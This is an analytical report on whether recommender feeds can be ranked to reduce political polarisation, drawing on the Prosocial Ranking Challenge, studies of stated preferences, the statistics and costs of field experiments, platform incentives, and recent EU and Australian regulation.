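| Reported for all five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Overall, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Support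 for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change detectably.

### Why pooling matters

Given the number of people assigned to each ranking, an effect had to reach about 0.035 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and three of the five effects were smaller. Pooling everyone who received a new ranking lowered the threshold to about 0.024. Stray and colleagues had registered this pooled analysis in advance, so they didn't choose it based on the results.

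But the pooled figure of −0.027 only estimates how much rankings designed by informed researchers reduce polarisation on average. No single feed had that effect, and a platform has to choose one. The results for individual rankings are a poor guide to that choice. Demoting toxic posts seems to have nearly tripled the effect of promoting bridging ones, from 0.015 to 0.042, but Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two.

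They also registered ten main outcomes. Even if none had really changed, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in user experience would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of roughly 0.02, would not.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, and with 0.96 in an earlier experiment that asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side. They suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. Encouragingly, all three effects are in the same direction, and the challenge is the closest to a replication of the earlier test on X. But Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points is a change in the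 gap between feelings towards the two parties. In the challenge, feelings towards the other party improved by only 0.025 standard deviations, which is not significant. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources found no effect on polarisation, so the finding may depend on which posts a ranking moves.

Even a reliable fall in polarisation would be only an indirect benefit. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some political scientists find little connection between disliking the other party and supporting undemocratic behaviour or violence. They found less polarisation but no change in support for violence, which fits that view, although such a small fall could hardly have had a visible effect on violence.

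### Does healthier ranking cost a platform its users' time?

Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs "do not preclude healthier algorithms", because the effects on engagement were small and sometimes positive. The effects were small in minutes, but participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in their desktop browsers. The changes therefore amount to about −7% on Facebook, +11% on X and −11% on Reddit. Meta has published a ranking improvement that raised sessions by 0.03%, so its managers would be unlikely to regard a 7% loss of time as small. The loss is also close to the 9% fall that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found on Facebook when they hid toxic posts. Some of the lost time may have moved to people's phones, where the extension couldn't record it.

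The overall time figures also seem to describe only two of the five rankings, because they almost exactly match the separately reported results for the two Perspective rankings combined. A simple average of all five would be about −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X, where the reported gain is more than twice as large. The statistical model may explain the match. It compares people who are the same number of days into the experiment on the same date, and it counts those days from early September for most of the control group, when the Perspective rankings began. The other three rankings began a month later, so few control users would be equally far into the experiment on the same date. The reported survey results come from a different model and do agree with the average of all five rankings.

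Chance may also account for some of the changes in time spent. Before the new rankings started, people assigned to them were spending about 10% more time on Facebook than the control group and 14% less on X. Neither difference was significant, and the analysis removes any lasting differences between people. But if part of each gap was temporary, it would have closed without any change in ranking, making it look as if the new rankings had reduced time on Facebook and increased it on X.

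One test on X still supports the optimistic view. The ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation, increased trust and kept people on X for about half a minute longer per day, without a detectable change in how they rated their experience. Stray and colleagues infer that we can't assume every platform would have to lose business to benefit society further. That seems right, and X could test the same ranking on phones at little risk.

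But the same ranking reduced time spent on Facebook, so Facebook's owner has much less reason to adopt it. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking of political posts, cut time spent on X by about 17% and had no significant effect on polarisation. This is not a decisive test of diverse engagement, because the system used a language model to predict what each side would approve of, and the researchers did not systematically check those predictions.

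None of this directly measures the effect on the business. Stray and colleagues recorded time spent and actions such as likes and shares, but not revenue, and how much a minute on X is worth to the company may depend on what people do with it.

### Better for society, worse for the user

The user-experience index is based on four questions about each platform: whether, in the past two weeks, the person had a meaningful connection with others there, learned something useful, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw content they consider bad for the world. The index worsened by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The larger of those two declines, 0.068 standard deviations, would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 47th.

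Stray and colleagues don't know what caused the decline, but they suggest that negative news is upsetting and that people find it unpleasant to see their beliefs contradicted. The inserted posts also came from accounts that users didn't follow, and may have displaced posts they valued. The decline was larger among Democrats, perhaps because their candidate lost the election halfway through the experiment.

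The index doesn't measure only value to the user, since a reader who learns about a war from a good newspaper may truthfully report seeing something bad for the world. But people who received Add News, which was designed to increase knowledge of current events, knew no more about them than the control group. None of the rankings changed well-being, and the pooled estimate rules out an average change of much more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

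Add News therefore reduced hostility between the parties but made people's experience of their feeds slightly worse. A platform might still want to use it, since other people benefit when someone becomes less hostile, but the platform couldn't honestly say the change gives users more of what they value.

Under Challenging Stereotypes, likes, shares and similar actions rose by about 11% across the three platforms, and by 39% on X, while people reported a worse experience. This result is even more awkward for critics of engagement, who usually blame engagement ranking for that combination, because it came from a ranking meant to correct people's misconceptions about their opponents. A team at X that judged the change by engagement would have launched it despite the worse experience.

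### Ranking by what people ideally want

A ranking can also be based on what users say would be good for them. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one model to predict the first answer and another to predict the second.

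In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and then received one recommendation from the other ten. Some got the article that an "actual" model predicted they would most want to read, some got the one that an "ideal" model predicted they would ideally want to read, and the rest got a random article. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. The next table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. Answers are on a seven-point scale except in the first row.

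| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the "ideal" recommendations also said they would pay 19% more for the service. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that both users and companies would gain from a system that recommends this way, though they expect companies to resist it because it reduces engagement.

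Their experiment probably overstates the benefits of the "ideal" system. Everybody had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, but most people on a real service would have ignored it. If people benefit only from articles they choose to read, an "ideal" article would have to benefit them 30% more per reading to make up for being chosen less often (40% versus 52%). It is also somewhat circular to recommend what people say they should read and then ask whether it made them better off. And what people say in a survey about using a service again, after reading one article, is much weaker evidence than whether they return to a feed.

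*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) also warns that people often can't explain their own preferences, so designers should use stated preferences to supplement behavioural data, not replace it. A combined score might recommend the finance article to someone who both approves of it and is reasonably likely to open it.

Khambatta and colleagues didn't measure how people felt about their political opponents, so we don't know whether serving ideal preferences would make a feed less hostile. It would for the person in their example, who is drawn to sensational opinion pieces but would ideally read even-handed reporting. But in the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from users' stated wishes, attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If people's ideals resemble those stated wishes, a feed could make its users better off by their own account without making them less hostile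 to one another.

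## Why does changing the objective take more than engineers, and what does it cost?

Khambatta and colleagues could have trained their "actual" and "ideal" models with identical code. The models recommended different articles because the researchers had asked people two different questions. Greater accuracy would have improved predictions of the answers to either question, but it would not have helped an engineer choose which question to ask.

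Researchers call recommender systems sociotechnical because their effects depend on people, institutions and software together. When Facebook changed its objective in 2018, software predicted who would comment, staff decided that a "significant" comment was worth 30 likes, and publishers and political parties then changed what they wrote. More accurate predictions would not have corrected the weight staff gave to comments or the publishers' incentives.

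According to *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), platforms that build a value into a recommender typically name an outcome they care about, define a metric for it, and use the metric to adjust what people see. Engineers are trained mainly for the last step.

### From a value to a ranking

In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues follow a hypothetical news service that wants its readers to see more political viewpoints. The example draws on the experience of co-authors who work on large recommenders, but it doesn't describe any particular company. They say there is little public documentation of how large platforms do this, so outsiders can't tell how typical the example is.

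The service first has to decide why it wants diversity. It might want to give readers more choice, to challenge the status quo, or to help people understand their political opponents. Each aim calls for different articles, and choosing among them is a question of ethics and political theory. Stray and colleagues suppose that the service wants to promote understanding. Its plan assumes that readers see too few viewpoints and that seeing more will make them more tolerant, but the evidence for both claims is mixed. A social psychologist would know that people sometimes reject opposing views when they see them. Without that advice, engineers could easily build a feed that makes people more hostile by showing them more opposing views.

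Trying a change on a few users first can reveal such problems cheaply. The researchers who ran the Prosocial Ranking Challenge say in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they didn't really have "a user testing cycle", and suggest that this may be why people's experience of their feeds got slightly worse.

Next, someone has to write a measure. Counting left-wing and right-wing sources is easy, but a page with one furious column from each side would score well. Stray and colleagues suggest asking raters whether a set of articles includes "constructive contributions from multiple perspectives". Journalists can help with this, but they don't have all the answers. *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit partnership of companies and civil society groups, describes a review of local news recommendations. For Des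 Moines, 85 of 100 top articles came from four outlets. The reviewers called for more variety but didn't say how many outlets would be enough, so an engineer would have to make up a number unless someone else provided it.

The service then has to check that the measure captures what its name suggests, which psychologists call construct validity. A good measure should agree with accepted measures of the same thing and differ from measures of other things. In the ranking challenge, Stray and colleagues found that several classifiers they had planned to use failed this check. The "nuance" classifier mostly measured comment length, which they blame on poor training data, so a ranking that used it would have partly rewarded length. The "severe toxicity" classifier gave nearly the same results as the ordinary toxicity classifier, so using both would have counted the same thing twice. Classifiers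 for profanity and flirtation flagged too many constructive comments. The researchers dropped all of these.

Raters also have to agree with one another more than they would by chance. If two raters each call 80% of article sets constructive, they would agree 68% of the time even if both were guessing, so an agreement rate of 75% is only 7 percentage points better than chance. A measure that is reliable overall can still mislead about some groups. If older people read more slowly, for example, reading time will overstate how much they like every article.

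Collecting the answers and labels requires a survey methodologist. Readers may say they welcome opposing views because it sounds good, and different groups may answer the same question differently. Paid raters avoid some of these problems, but their labels depend on whom the company hires, and some of the work may harm their mental health. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and how long it will stay relevant. This method depends on employing editors, so it does not work for a platform whose users write the posts.

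This work also needs lawyers and privacy specialists, because a service can't tell which views are new to a reader without learning something about her politics. In the challenge's published rules, Stray and colleagues let entrants use commercial language models such as GPT-4 for prototypes, but barred the final versions from sending participants' data to any outside service. A team that left privacy until the end might have built a ranking system that it wasn't allowed to run.

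The service needs machine learning to train a predictor. Most feeds score each item separately, but diversity is a property of the whole set. Ten articles that each score well might all be about Donald Trump. If the service has 200 candidates and wants the best ten, there are about 22 quadrillion possible sets, far too many to score, so engineers need a shortcut to find a good one. They also have to find it quickly. The challenge's rules allowed about a tenth of a second for each ranking.

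The service then has to decide how much weight to give diversity. Suppose that full weight raises the share of readers who see several perspectives from 40% to 50% and cuts reading time by 2%, while half the weight raises the share to 48% and cuts reading time by 0.5%. An economist would notice that gaining the last two percentage points cuts reading time by three times as much as gaining the first eight. Someone who compared only full weight with no weight might reject the idea. But economics can't determine how much reading time a better-informed public is worth. Stray and colleagues say that staff settle such questions by negotiating.

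Changes made after launch can undo the improvement. Teams therefore often set "guardrails", which limit how far any new feature may reduce the diversity score, but small losses can still add up. If 20 changes each lower the score by 1%, perhaps too little for any one test to detect, the score falls by about 18% in total. The company needs a long holdout or regular monitoring to notice this.

Publishers may also learn to game the measure. They could add a token quotation from the other side to every article, which would raise the classifier's score without improving readers' understanding. New surveys can show when the classifier's scores no longer match people's judgements. Stray and colleagues also recommend ethnographic research, in which researchers study people's experience closely, to learn what readers make of a news service that encourages them to be "more tolerant". Some might find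 it condescending, which no metric would reveal.

This describes good practice but doesn't prove that mixed teams get better results. Facebook employed social scientists and surveyed users before its 2018 change, and still chose point values that the survey didn't support. A company can have the right expertise and give it little influence over the weights. The faulty classifiers are better evidence for the narrower claim that a team without the relevant expertise may not notice that its system is rewarding the wrong thing.

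### How many people a test needs

Testing whether the new ranking works is expensive mainly because the effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are so small, typically below 0.05 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

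The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

Data from before the experiment can greatly reduce the required sample size. People differ a lot in how much they dislike the other party, mostly for reasons unrelated to the feed. If researchers know how each person felt beforehand, they can adjust for these differences statistically. When answers before and after the experiment have correlation r, the best simple adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r².

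| True effect (SD) | People per group, no baseline | With r = 0.7 | With r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 8,900 | 3,300 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 |

The researchers running the ranking challenge planned for about 1,500 people per ranking, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations (SD). The average effect on polarisation was 0.027 SD. A simple comparison would need about 21,500 people per group to detect an effect that small. The researchers could detect it partly by pooling all five rankings and partly by surveying everybody beforehand.

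They used a slightly different adjustment, comparing how much each person's answers changed. With one survey before and one after, this multiplies the required sample by 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between people's answers to the two surveys. The sample can be a fifth as large when r is 0.9, but there is no saving at 0.5, and below 0.5 the adjustment makes the estimate less precise.

In the challenge's own results, baseline data seems to have made the estimates much more precise for polarisation but less precise for knowledge of the news. By a rough calculation, about 2,200 people answered a later survey in each comparison of one ranking with the control group. Without baseline data, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would have been about 0.045 SD. Stray and colleagues report standard errors of 0.017 to 0.019 for polarisation, which would otherwise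 have required surveying about six times as many people. For knowledge of the news, they report about 0.066, which is worse than if they had ignored the baseline. The quiz used new headlines in each survey, so a person's earlier score was probably a poor guide to their later one.

The finding that Add News did not improve people's knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the experiment could have missed a small improvement. With a standard error of 0.066, it had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the improvement was at least 0.18 standard deviations.

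Baseline data also give engagement an advantage over other measures. A platform already knows what every user clicked on last month, so it can make its tests of clicks more precise at almost no cost. To do the same with a survey, it has to survey the same people twice. It could use their past behaviour as the baseline instead, but a correlation of 0.3 between that behaviour and their survey answers would reduce the required sample by only 9%.

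Even very large platforms can struggle to collect enough survey answers. A company that wants to detect an effect of 0.01 SD without baseline data needs 314,000 answers across its two groups. If 2% of people respond, it has to ask nearly 16 million people. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new ranking in 2018, enough to detect an effect of about 0.018 SD if it had split them into two equal groups.

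A small company may be unable to detect effects of the usual size. Suppose a service with a million users keeps 5% of them in a holdout for a year, and 2% of users answer its well-being survey. It gets 1,000 answers from the holdout and 19,000 from everyone else, so it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.09 SD or more. To reliably detect an effect of 0.05 SD, it would have to keep nearly a fifth of its users in the holdout, where they would go without a year's improvements.

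*Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary based partly on conversations with platform designers, reports that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms run no holdouts longer than a business quarter. The institute notes that large holdouts are a particular burden for small services because they slow the testing of features those services need to grow. Any platform can run only a limited number of meaningful holdouts at once, since each one takes users away from the others.

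Companies try to avoid the wait by finding a short-term measure that predicts the long-term one. But if a company tries many changes and picks the best result, it will usually overestimate the benefit. If it tests ten rankings that have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.018 SD, the best of the ten will on average appear to improve the outcome by about 0.028 SD. That is roughly the effect that the ranking challenge found on polarisation. The company can correct this by choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring its effect with the rest, but it then needs more people for the same precision.

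### What one experiment cost

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows what such work costs outsiders. In January 2024, its organisers expected to pay about $50,000 to recruit enough people to test each ranking. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, written shortly after that November's election, reported that the project had cost almost a million dollars so far, including over $400,000 for software.

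About 50 people had worked on it by then, not counting suppliers and universities' support staff. The core team of seven came from computer science, political science, economics, computational social science and engineering. A panel of academics judged the entries, and other teams wrote the rankings. The acknowledgments in the final paper list 11 engineers.

Recruitment cost more than $400,000, and over 80% of that went on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. The team had budgeted $20 per participant, based on a smaller 2022 study that recruited through Facebook advertisements. In an election year, the same kind of advertising cost $50 to $90 for each person who installed the extension. The team turned to about a dozen market research firms instead and spent $60 to $65 per participant.

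The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team reports that out of every 1,000 people who start the screening survey, roughly 300 qualify and say they are interested, 60 install the extension, and 30 complete the first survey and keep the extension. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people in all, and believe that for a few weeks they used up nearly everyone the market research industry could supply, so more money might not have made recruitment any faster.

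The study's public registration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) listed an expected sample of about 15,000 people at the start and at most 12,000 in the final survey. More than 15,000 joined, but only 9,386 kept the extension for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Recruitment spending came to at least $107 per final survey response. Many participants were confused about when they would be paid, which the researchers suspect is one reason so many left. Next time, the researchers would send clearer and more frequent messages.

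The researchers lost data as well as money to software problems. Building the software and finding participants took so long that they postponed the experiment by two months. Because of a bug, they had emailed only a third of participants about the pre-election survey by the day before the election, when they discovered the problem. Another bug made their records of which Facebook posts people had seen before September unreliable, so they had to drop one of their planned measures of engagement.

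These figures allow a rough cost estimate for a simpler study that tests one ranking for an effect of 0.03 SD on polarisation. If baseline data make the sample six times as informative, each of the two groups needs about 2,900 people who answer a later survey. In the challenge, 53% of the people who kept the extension answered the later survey. At that rate, the study would need about 11,000 participants in total, which at $60 each comes to roughly $660,000, not including the cost of writing the code.

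The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks it could halve the cost per participant by planning better and sharing one panel among several studies. Other teams could also reuse its software. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes another approach, which uses Bluesky, a social network whose app researchers can adapt. This saves them from intercepting another company's feed, but they still have to run their own version of the app on secure servers, write its privacy documents, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants.

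*The Real Costs of Collaborative CSS* (Budak, 2026) is an interview about computational social science. Its introduction describes the field's large collaborative projects as "brutally expensive, slow, and hard to coordinate". Budak, who helped design the challenge, discusses these difficulties, as well as how hard it is to construct outcome measures and researchers' reliance on toxicity scores.

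A platform already has the users and the software, so it can show a new ranking to millions of people without spending $60 on each. The main things it would give up are probably staff time, any engagement the new ranking loses, and the chance to run other tests on the same users. It can also run far larger surveys. Meta collected nearly 200,000 answers just to compare the three questions in its research on retention. So although the challenge's million dollars is a good indication of what independent evidence costs, it is a poor estimate of what a company would have to spend.

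### Do companies lack knowledge or motive?

A large platform could easily afford to spend a million dollars on research, which suggests that something else is keeping it from changing its objective. Critics say that companies already know how to build better feeds but choose not to because engagement makes money. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Facebook, where Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend a fix for false content if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions".

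In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed two researchers who give both explanations some weight. One, Ravi Iyer, worked at Meta for about four and a half years. He says companies understand some of the solutions and have good people working on them, but that it is hard to convince someone to accept worse results now for a benefit that takes two years to appear. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that companies often tie employees' performance targets to engagement. An employee who proposes a better feed may therefore be asking colleagues to miss their targets.

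The other researcher, Jonathan Stray, points out that companies keep their findings from each other for competitive reasons, and that academics can't run the same experiments. Smaller and newer platforms may not know that quality terms can raise retention in the long run, so even those that care only about profit may not adopt them.

Public broadcasters have less reason than commercial platforms to maximise advertising, but Partnership on AI reported after its 2020 workshop that engagement dominated recommendations at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC. This suggests that they lacked a good alternative measure, though a broadcaster may also want large audiences to justify its public funding.

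Motive is probably the bigger obstacle for the largest platforms, while small ones may lack the knowledge even if they have the motive. The two problems also make each other worse, because a manager can't take credit for an improvement nobody has measured, and a company has little reason to pay for measurements that would make its current targets look bad.

### Can new methods make the change cheap?

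Language models can label posts much more cheaply than human raters can, and some new methods let a company change its ranking without retraining the underlying model. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose one such method, called NAILS. An editor chooses the mix of categories that a news site should recommend. The system then multiplies each article's predicted probability of a click by:

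desired share of the article's category ÷ share the current model gives it

Suppose the current model gives entertainment 40% of recommendations and politics 10%, and the editor wants 25% for each. The system multiplies the scores of entertainment articles by 0.625 and those of politics articles by 2.5. For a reader with a 30% chance of clicking on a celebrity story and a 10% chance of clicking on a political one, the scores become 0.19 and 0.25, so the political story moves ahead. For a reader whose chances are 50% and 5%, the scores become 0.31 and 0.13, and the celebrity story stays on top. The method changes the overall mix but still takes individual tastes into account. The editor can also apply only part of the adjustment.

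Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on records from Ekstra Bladet, a Danish newspaper. The system became slightly better at predicting what readers clicked on when they aimed for the mix of articles that editors made available, but generally worse when they aimed for equal shares of every category. They used only past data, so they don't know how readers would respond to the new recommendations.

Whether even this simple method worked depends on what the editor wanted. Kruse and colleagues measured the mismatch between the editors' mix and each reader's top ten articles on a scale where zero is a perfect match. The version of NAILS that picks the highest-scoring articles reduced the average mismatch only from 3.80 to 3.42, while an older method reduced it to 0.50. But when they added up the recommendations to all readers, NAILS came closer to the editors' mix. A newspaper can reach its overall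 target by giving political readers more politics and everybody else very little. That may satisfy an editor who cares about the paper's total output, but it doesn't help an editor who wants people to understand their opponents.

Cheap methods therefore reduce the cost of labels and implementation, which is valuable, especially for a small publisher, but not the cost of deciding what to aim for or finding out whether readers are better off. Even with free software, the ranking challenge would have spent over $400,000 on recruitment.

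Cheaper labels might even make careful testing more important. A company that can create a new quality score in an afternoon can try hundreds, and some will look good by chance. It may also skip the step where someone would notice that a score meant to measure nuance actually measures length.

### Who should choose the measure?

Bringing in ethicists and psychologists also raises the objection that experts have no right to decide what other people should value. Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values for recommenders from policy documents and earlier research, then refined it with about 40 people from member organisations of Partnership on AI. They present it as a starting point and don't claim it is universal. Still, a group like that may care more about civic life and less about entertainment than most users do.

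A platform can't avoid the problem by leaving engagement in place, because someone at the company already decides how many likes a comment is worth. Iyer told Hendrix that "Not making a choice is still a choice". But the fact that companies already make such decisions doesn't give the experts any better claim to make them.

Many researchers conclude that the people affected should help choose the measures. Stray and colleagues give practical as well as moral grounds for this, since people may accept one metric and reject another with identical results because of how the company chose it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) describes product teams that used panels of users to help define "meaningful" interactions. It argues that companies should regularly revise such measures with users, because they are only proxies for well-being.

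Stray and colleagues describe a case where participants shaped the ranking formula. A non-profit had to match food donated by supermarkets with volunteer drivers and local food banks. Researchers worked with representatives of the groups involved, identified their priorities, and turned these into a function for ranking the possible matches.

Participants could do this partly because the groups were few and the choices concrete. A global platform has many more kinds of users, and most users will never have thought about how to weight a reply against a share. Stray and colleagues mention "digital juries" and citizens' assemblies, in which a panel of ordinary people would decide on behalf of everyone else. Experts could advise the members before they decided, for instance by telling them that one option had reduced hostility in a trial but made the feed less enjoyable.

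Even a fair process may not produce a clear answer. Suppose that users fall into three equal groups:

- One prefers an informative feed to a calm one, and a calm one to an entertaining one.
- Another prefers calm to entertaining, and entertaining to informative.
- The rest prefer entertaining to informative, and informative to calm.

Suppose two thirds of users prefer an informative feed to a calm one, two thirds prefer a calm feed to an entertaining one, and two thirds prefer an entertaining feed to an informative one. Whichever feed the company picks, a majority would rather have a different one. A mixture of all three might be a good compromise, but users could disagree in the same way about the mixture. Somebody has to choose the voting rule, and that choice can decide which feed wins.

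Participation can also favour people with time and confidence. In work listed by Partnership on AI, Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi argue that existing inequalities limit how well people can use the choices a system offers them, for example because they lack information or can't afford the best option. Paying participants would help. The workshop's report suggests paying a panel of users for more detailed feedback, perhaps one answer a day, so that a platform could see how their opinions change as it adjusts their feeds. At a dollar a day each, a panel of 10,000 people would cost about $3.7 million a year, which would be affordable for a large platform but not for most small ones.

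Another proposal from the workshop is to let different organisations create different feeds. Someone who trusts the BBC could choose its ranking for news, and someone who trusts a particular doctor could choose hers for health. People would then not have to agree on a single set of values. But since so few people change their settings, most would probably keep the platform's default feed, and somebody would still have to choose that default.

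## Would platforms make this investment without being required to?

For now, a platform's managers choose its default feed. They would change it without legal pressure if they expected to profit, and there are good reasons to think some changes would be profitable.

### The business case

A platform that sells advertising needs people to keep coming back for years, so its executives have reason to care more about retention than about clicks. Experiments at YouTube and Facebook suggested that demoting low-quality items can reduce use at first and increase it later. Some Facebook staff expected the same, warning in an internal study that the company could "keep feeding users fast-food, but that only works for so long", according to a BBC investigation from March 2026 that MyJoyOnline republished.

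Suppose, for illustration, that a less irritating feed costs a company 1% of its revenue in each of the first three quarters and adds 1% in every quarter after that. Over three years, the company gains a net 6% of one quarter's revenue. It could want this for the profit alone, but it would have to accept the early losses and run a test long enough to detect the gain.

A company's business model also affects how much it depends on attention. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found the most promising feed designs on platforms that don't rely on ordinary advertising, which earns revenue from views and clicks. LinkedIn and the dating app Hinge carry advertisements but also charge some users, who will pay only if they get something they value, such as a better job or a partner. Hinge also asks users how their dates went, which it can't learn from their swipes.

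Subscriptions don't fully solve the problem, though. A user who finds a partner on Hinge stops paying, so if Hinge looked only at retention, it would count her success as a loss. Someone can also pay for a video service every month and regret many of the evenings they spend on it. The institute collected examples but did not compare similar companies with different business models. One example is Sparkable, a non-profit social network that favours posts approved by people who have disagreed before. Its choices are weak evidence of what a company with shareholders and billions of users would do.

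The business case also applies only to changes that eventually increase retention or revenue. Even a patient company would reject a new ranking that made people less hostile but slightly less likely to return.

### What staff are judged on

Even a profitable change can fail if the people who would have to make it don't benefit. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 specialists convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, says that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, while investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. The institute later found that promotions or bonuses can depend on engagement targets.

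In the invented example, a manager with six-month targets would have to report a 1% loss in both quarters. By the time revenue rose, she might have moved to another job. Her company might never find out she was right, because most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a quarter.

More than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders described such pressures at Meta and TikTok to the BBC. One former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, had worked on reducing "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal, such as conspiracy theories and misogyny. He said that a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting such posts where users were engaging with them, because Meta was losing to TikTok. He said colleagues feared for the share price and looked for another 2% or 3% of revenue in the next quarter.

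Matt Motyl, who ran large ranking experiments at Meta until 2023, said safety staff needed the agreement of the teams in charge of Reels, Instagram's short-video service, before they could launch a protective feature there. Those teams' targets gave them an incentive to refuse, he said, because toxic material gets more engagement. Another former senior employee said Meta invested in 700 staff to expand Reels while it denied safety teams two specialists in child protection and ten in election integrity.

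The engineers who built TikTok's recommender seem to have had little reason to think about harm. Ruofan Ding, who worked on it until 2024, said that they saw every post as just an ID number and relied on other teams to remove harmful ones. He compared this to building a car, where the engine team trusts the brake team to do a good job. An engineer in that position can meet every target without considering whether the videos benefit users.

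Meta denies that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and says it has invested heavily in safety and introduced accounts for teenagers with built-in protections. TikTok called the claims "fabricated". Meta's denial is compatible with much of what its former staff describe, because once a team stops limiting borderline posts, a ranking score based on engagement can promote them without anyone intending it.

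Several of the BBC's sources are anonymous, and people who go to the press are probably unhappier with their employer than most. *Better Feeds* is not fully independent of Motyl's account, because he is one of the 16 specialists behind it. The internal documents are stronger evidence. According to one, bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than on Instagram's main feed, hate speech 19% more and violence and incitement 7% more. But Reels may attract different users and videos, so these figures don't show that pressure for engagement caused the difference. Similar accusations have since reached court, including in a case covered by Euronews' *Meta 'knew and did nothing,' whistleblower reveals in child safety trial* (2026).

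### Rivals and bystanders

Competition can stop a company from changing its feed even when its managers would like to. Suppose two rival platforms each get 50 minutes of a person's day. If only one adopts a calmer feed, it loses 5 minutes, of which 3 go to its rival and 2 to sleep. If both do, each loses 5 minutes but gains 3 from the other, for a net loss of 2. A company that could accept losing 2 minutes but not 5 would make the change only if its rival had to make it too.

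Some users do switch in this way, as they did when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts. Fear of losing users may matter more than the losses themselves. Brandon Silverman, who sold his monitoring tool CrowdTangle to Facebook in 2016, told the BBC that Mark Zuckerberg was "very paranoid" about competition and that no amount of money was too much when he saw a threat.

Companies also have little financial reason to reduce harm to people who don't use their services. If a false post about a vaccine earns a platform advertising revenue and someone without an account gets infected as a result, the platform loses nothing.

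A TikTok safety worker's account suggests that companies respond to outsiders who have power over them. He told the BBC that his team had to handle some politicians' complaints before reports about teenagers, because TikTok wanted good relations with governments that might regulate or ban it. In one case, he said, a complaint about a politician being compared to a chicken ranked above a 17-year-old's report of cyberbullying and impersonation. TikTok says this misrepresents its system and that dedicated teams handle child safety separately. If the worker is right, legal penalties could make companies take other people's complaints just as seriously.

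### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care* explains that the Act requires them to offer at least one recommender system that is not based on profiling, the automated use of data about an individual. The platforms don't have to draw attention to this option, and some made it hard to find, according to analysts in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. The EU has also been scrutinising Meta over products that may be addictive to children.

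Australia has tried to deal with the problem of hidden settings. The government published a draft Digital Duty of Care bill in September 2026 and introduced it in parliament on 15 October. Parliament passed it on 25 November, after the governing Labor Party reached a late agreement with the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

Australia's new digital duty of care law will let people over 16 choose between a feed with recommended posts and one with only posts from accounts they follow. The law takes effect 12 months after its passage, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*, so nobody yet knows how many people will switch. The September draft required platforms to prompt users repeatedly, according to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*.

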